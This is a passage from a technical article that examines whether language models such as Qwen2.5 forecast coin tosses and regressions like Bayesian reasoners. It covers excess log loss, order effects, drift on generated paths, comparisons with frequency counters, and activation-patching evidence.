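If the Bayesian forecast is 0.30 and two equally likely orders lead to forecasts of 0.25 and 0.35, the average forecast equals the Bayesian one and the first term is zero. The whole loss is $J$, about 0.009 bits, and it comes from relying on one arbitrary order instead of averaging over both.

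Chlon and colleagues measured these quantities on Qwen2.5, with a Beta(1/2,1/2) prior as the reference for coins. After 256 tosses, the excess log loss for the next toss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. When the data had four possible values instead of two, the excess was 0.039 and 0.022 bits, respectively.

The model's excess loss of 0.020 bits is 2 per cent of the one bit carried by a fair coin toss, but it is large compared with what a Bayesian loses by not knowing the coin's bias. For a coin with a bias of 0.3, a Bayesian's uncertainty about the bias after 256 tosses has a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points, which adds roughly 0.003 bits to the expected loss on the next toss. A constant forecast error of 7 or 8 points would add about 0.020 bits.

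Most of the divergence seems to come from the order of the tosses. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the forecasts over many orders, the divergence at 256 tosses was 0.0022 bits for the smaller model and 0.0010 for the larger. These figures measure the divergence in the opposite direction, which makes little difference when two forecasts are close. So the averaged forecast is about as good as the Bayesian one, but a user who supplies a single list does not get the average.

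Results on other tasks were less favorable. In a regression task with one input, where the model predicted the next digit after 100 examples, the excess was 0.131 bits for the smaller model and 0.160 for the larger. In a question-answering test with 3,059 items, where the order of the supporting passages should not have mattered, order sensitivity alone increased Qwen2.5-7B's log loss by 0.104 nats (0.15 bits) per token and Llama-3.1-8B's by about a tenth as much.

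Chlon and colleagues state that their results do not show that transformers contain literal posterior distributions or that order effects are harmless. They also state that the coin figures of 0.020 and 0.011 bits are for an adjusted forecast, which mixes 99 per cent of the model's forecast with 1 per cent of a uniform one. The mixing prevents an enormous penalty when the model gives an outcome almost no chance, so the figures may understate the loss of the unadjusted model.

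### Low loss and long paths

Chlon and colleagues sum over histories from the reference process, but the martingale property concerns histories that the model generates. A model can predict real tosses well and still go wrong on histories it generates, because its errors become part of the data for later forecasts.

The two are connected, but loosely. If the excess loss is $\varepsilon$ nats per toss along Bayesian histories, the divergence between the two distributions over whole paths of $m$ tosses is $m\varepsilon$. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event on the path, such as heads at the last toss, can differ between the model and the Bayesian by at most

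$$\sqrt{\frac{m\,\varepsilon}{2}} .$$

An excess of 0.020 bits per toss is 0.0139 nats. If the excess stays at that level, the limit on how far the average forecast can stray is 0.42 after 25 generated tosses and 0.83 after 100. Beyond 144 tosses, the limit exceeds one and excludes nothing. To guarantee that the average forecast strays by no more than 0.036 over 100 tosses, the excess would have to be below 0.00004 bits per toss, about 500 times smaller than the measured value.

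A small loss can also accompany a real drift. The forecaster that writes a 1 on 5 per cent of tosses gives heads a probability of 0.335 when the observed share is 0.30. This raises its loss on the next toss by about 0.004 bits, a fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's excess, yet the earlier calculation showed an unmistakable drift over 1,000 generated tosses.

So Chlon's group and Falck's could both be right about the same model. Excess log loss is the relevant measure when someone asks for the next forecast and then observes the real outcome. But drift matters when the model fills in the rest of a trial, and low loss on real data is very weak evidence that drift is small.

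### A frequency counter that passes

Suppose now that a model passes. The forecaster might still be nothing more than a running count. The Bayesian bootstrap described earlier is a plug-in predictor of this kind, which forecasts with the share of heads so far and counts each generated toss like a real one. After 15 heads in 50 tosses, its expected next forecast is

$$0.3\cdot\frac{16}{51}+0.7\cdot\frac{15}{51}=\frac{15.3}{51}=0.3 .$$

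It has the martingale property, its continuations are exchangeable, and it passes the check on spread. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, the proportion of heads in its long continuations has a variance of 0.0049, compared with 0.0047 for the uniform-prior Bayesian. None of the three coin checks can distinguish it from that Bayesian.

For normal draws with a known variance of one, the corresponding predictor uses the running average as the mean and always generates with variance one. Given the observed data, the expected value of future draws stays constant, but their variance grows. The next draw has variance 1 and the one after that has variance $1+1/(n+1)^2$, because the running average will have moved. This violates the martingale property, but after 100 observed draws the variance grows by only 0.003 over the next 50. The matching statistic has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05 with 200 paths,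 so a predictor that ignores all uncertainty about the mean would pass the test.

The two kinds of forecaster differ most at the start of a list. After a single head, the counter gives heads a probability of 1 on the next toss, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior gives it 2/3. Chlon and colleagues used this difference to test whether counting explains Qwen2.5's forecasts. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model on coins, averaged over orders. The two middle columns show how much closer, in bits, the model was to the Bayesian reference than to each rival.

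| Tosses in the prompt | Divergence from the Bayesian reference | Closer than to the raw frequency by | Closer than to the add-one rule by | Records where the raw frequency rules out an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.017 | 52% |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 25% |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 12% |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 8% |

The model clearly does not predict with raw frequencies after only a few tosses. With four possible values and a single example, the gap was 3.3 bits. But much of this gap comes from leaving some probability for outcomes that have not yet occurred, which any sensible smoothing rule does. The add-one rule, which adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count, is hardly an alternative to a Bayesian explanation, because it is the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior. Its near tie with the reference only means that the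 model's implicit prior is somewhere near the priors of these two forecasts.

Regression provides a better contrast. Ordinary least squares gives the same central prediction as the Bayesian reference, so the two differ only in the width of the forecast. The Bayesian widens it by an amount that depends on the question:

$$\sigma^2+x_*^{\top}\Sigma_n\,x_* ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $x_*$ is the new input and $\Sigma_n$ is the posterior covariance of the coefficients. The plug-in uses $\sigma^2$ alone. With one input and four examples, Qwen2.5-7B's forecast was 0.77 bits from the Bayesian one and 1.43 bits from the plug-in, and it was closer to the Bayesian in 95 per cent of cases. With 16 examples the distances were 0.47 and 0.63 bits.

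A model whose forecasts were merely too vague would also be closer to the wider of two references, and 0.77 bits is far from a match. The correlation across questions between the width of the model's forecasts and the Bayesian width is more specific evidence. It was between 0.57 and 0.83, and vagueness alone would not produce it. The model seems to be less certain about the questions where its examples provide less information, as a forecaster with uncertain coefficients should be.

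### Counts inside the network

Chlon and colleagues also looked at the activations, the numbers that the network computes between its input and its forecast. A linear readout recovered the number of ones and the number of tosses almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B ($R^2=0.9998$). This shows only that the activations contain this information, and the network might not use it.

Activation patching tests whether it does. The experiment used pairs of coin prompts with different counts. For each pair, the researchers copied a small part of the activations from the first prompt into the network while it processed the second, and measured how far the forecast moved towards the first prompt's forecast. The score was

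$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{second}}}{D_{\text{first}}-D_{\text{second}}},$$

where $D$ is the difference between the network's scores for the two possible outcomes. A value of 1 means that the patch completely restored the first forecast, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Copying four directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B gave scores of 0.88 at layer 24 and 0.85 at layer 26. Random directions of the same size gave about −0.05 at both layers. The researchers fitted the four directions on separate pairs of prompts, so the effect is unlikely to be an artifact of the test pairs. This is good evidence that the network's forecast depends causally on a compact summary that changes with the count.

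For an exchangeable coin model, a Bayesian needs only the number of heads and the number of tosses to forecast the next toss. The running-frequency predictor uses the same two numbers. It divides heads by tosses, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior adds 1 to the heads and 2 to the tosses before dividing. Patching locates the quantities behind the network's forecast but does not show which of these formulas the network applies to them.

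### Exchangeable prediction as Bayesian inference

Ye and Namkoong argue that a sequence model with exchangeable forecasts performs explicit Bayesian inference, an observation they call tautological, so they would not regard the missing formula as a gap. On this view, the forecasts are the Bayesian model, and there is no further fact about whether the network "really" multiplies a prior by a likelihood. Also on this view, pretraining selects a prior by how well it predicts past sequences, which statisticians call empirical Bayes, and generating a long continuation draws a parameter from the posterior.

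The running-frequency predictor then counts as Bayesian once its record contains both a head and a tail, because its continuations from that point are exchangeable. It is not Bayesian from the first toss, because it becomes certain after one observation, and under a proper prior that can happen only if the forecaster was already sure that all tosses would match. This classification follows from de Finetti's theorem as a claim about forecasts, but it will seem too generous to anyone who wants "Bayesian" to describe a computation.

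The tautology also requires exchangeability at every length and from every history, including the empty one, whereas a martingale test usually starts from one record of 20 to 100 points and checks a few averages. Comparing next-point forecasts with a Bayesian reference can miss differences too. Aswadi and colleagues describe a regression with two coefficients and one observation, where two different priors lead to posteriors with the same mean. For a certain new input, both posteriors give the same central prediction, but one predicts a single cluster of answers and the other predicts two.

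Their alternative is to recover the model's beliefs from long generated paths. They trained a small transformer on coin sequences with uniformly distributed biases and let it generate from an empty prompt. The shares of heads on these paths closely followed the uniform prior. After a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses, they closely followed Beta(6,28), the exact posterior. A frequency counter could not generate from an empty prompt, because it has no forecast for the first toss.

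Nobody knows the right prior for a general-purpose language model in advance, but a tester could still check whether the model updates whatever prior it has by Bayes' rule. Paths generated from an empty list would give the model's prior over the coin's bias. The tester could update that prior on 50 real tosses by Bayes' rule and compare the result with the model's actual posterior, given by paths generated after the same 50 tosses. However, the paths must be long enough for the share of heads to settle, and Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B drifted most on such paths.
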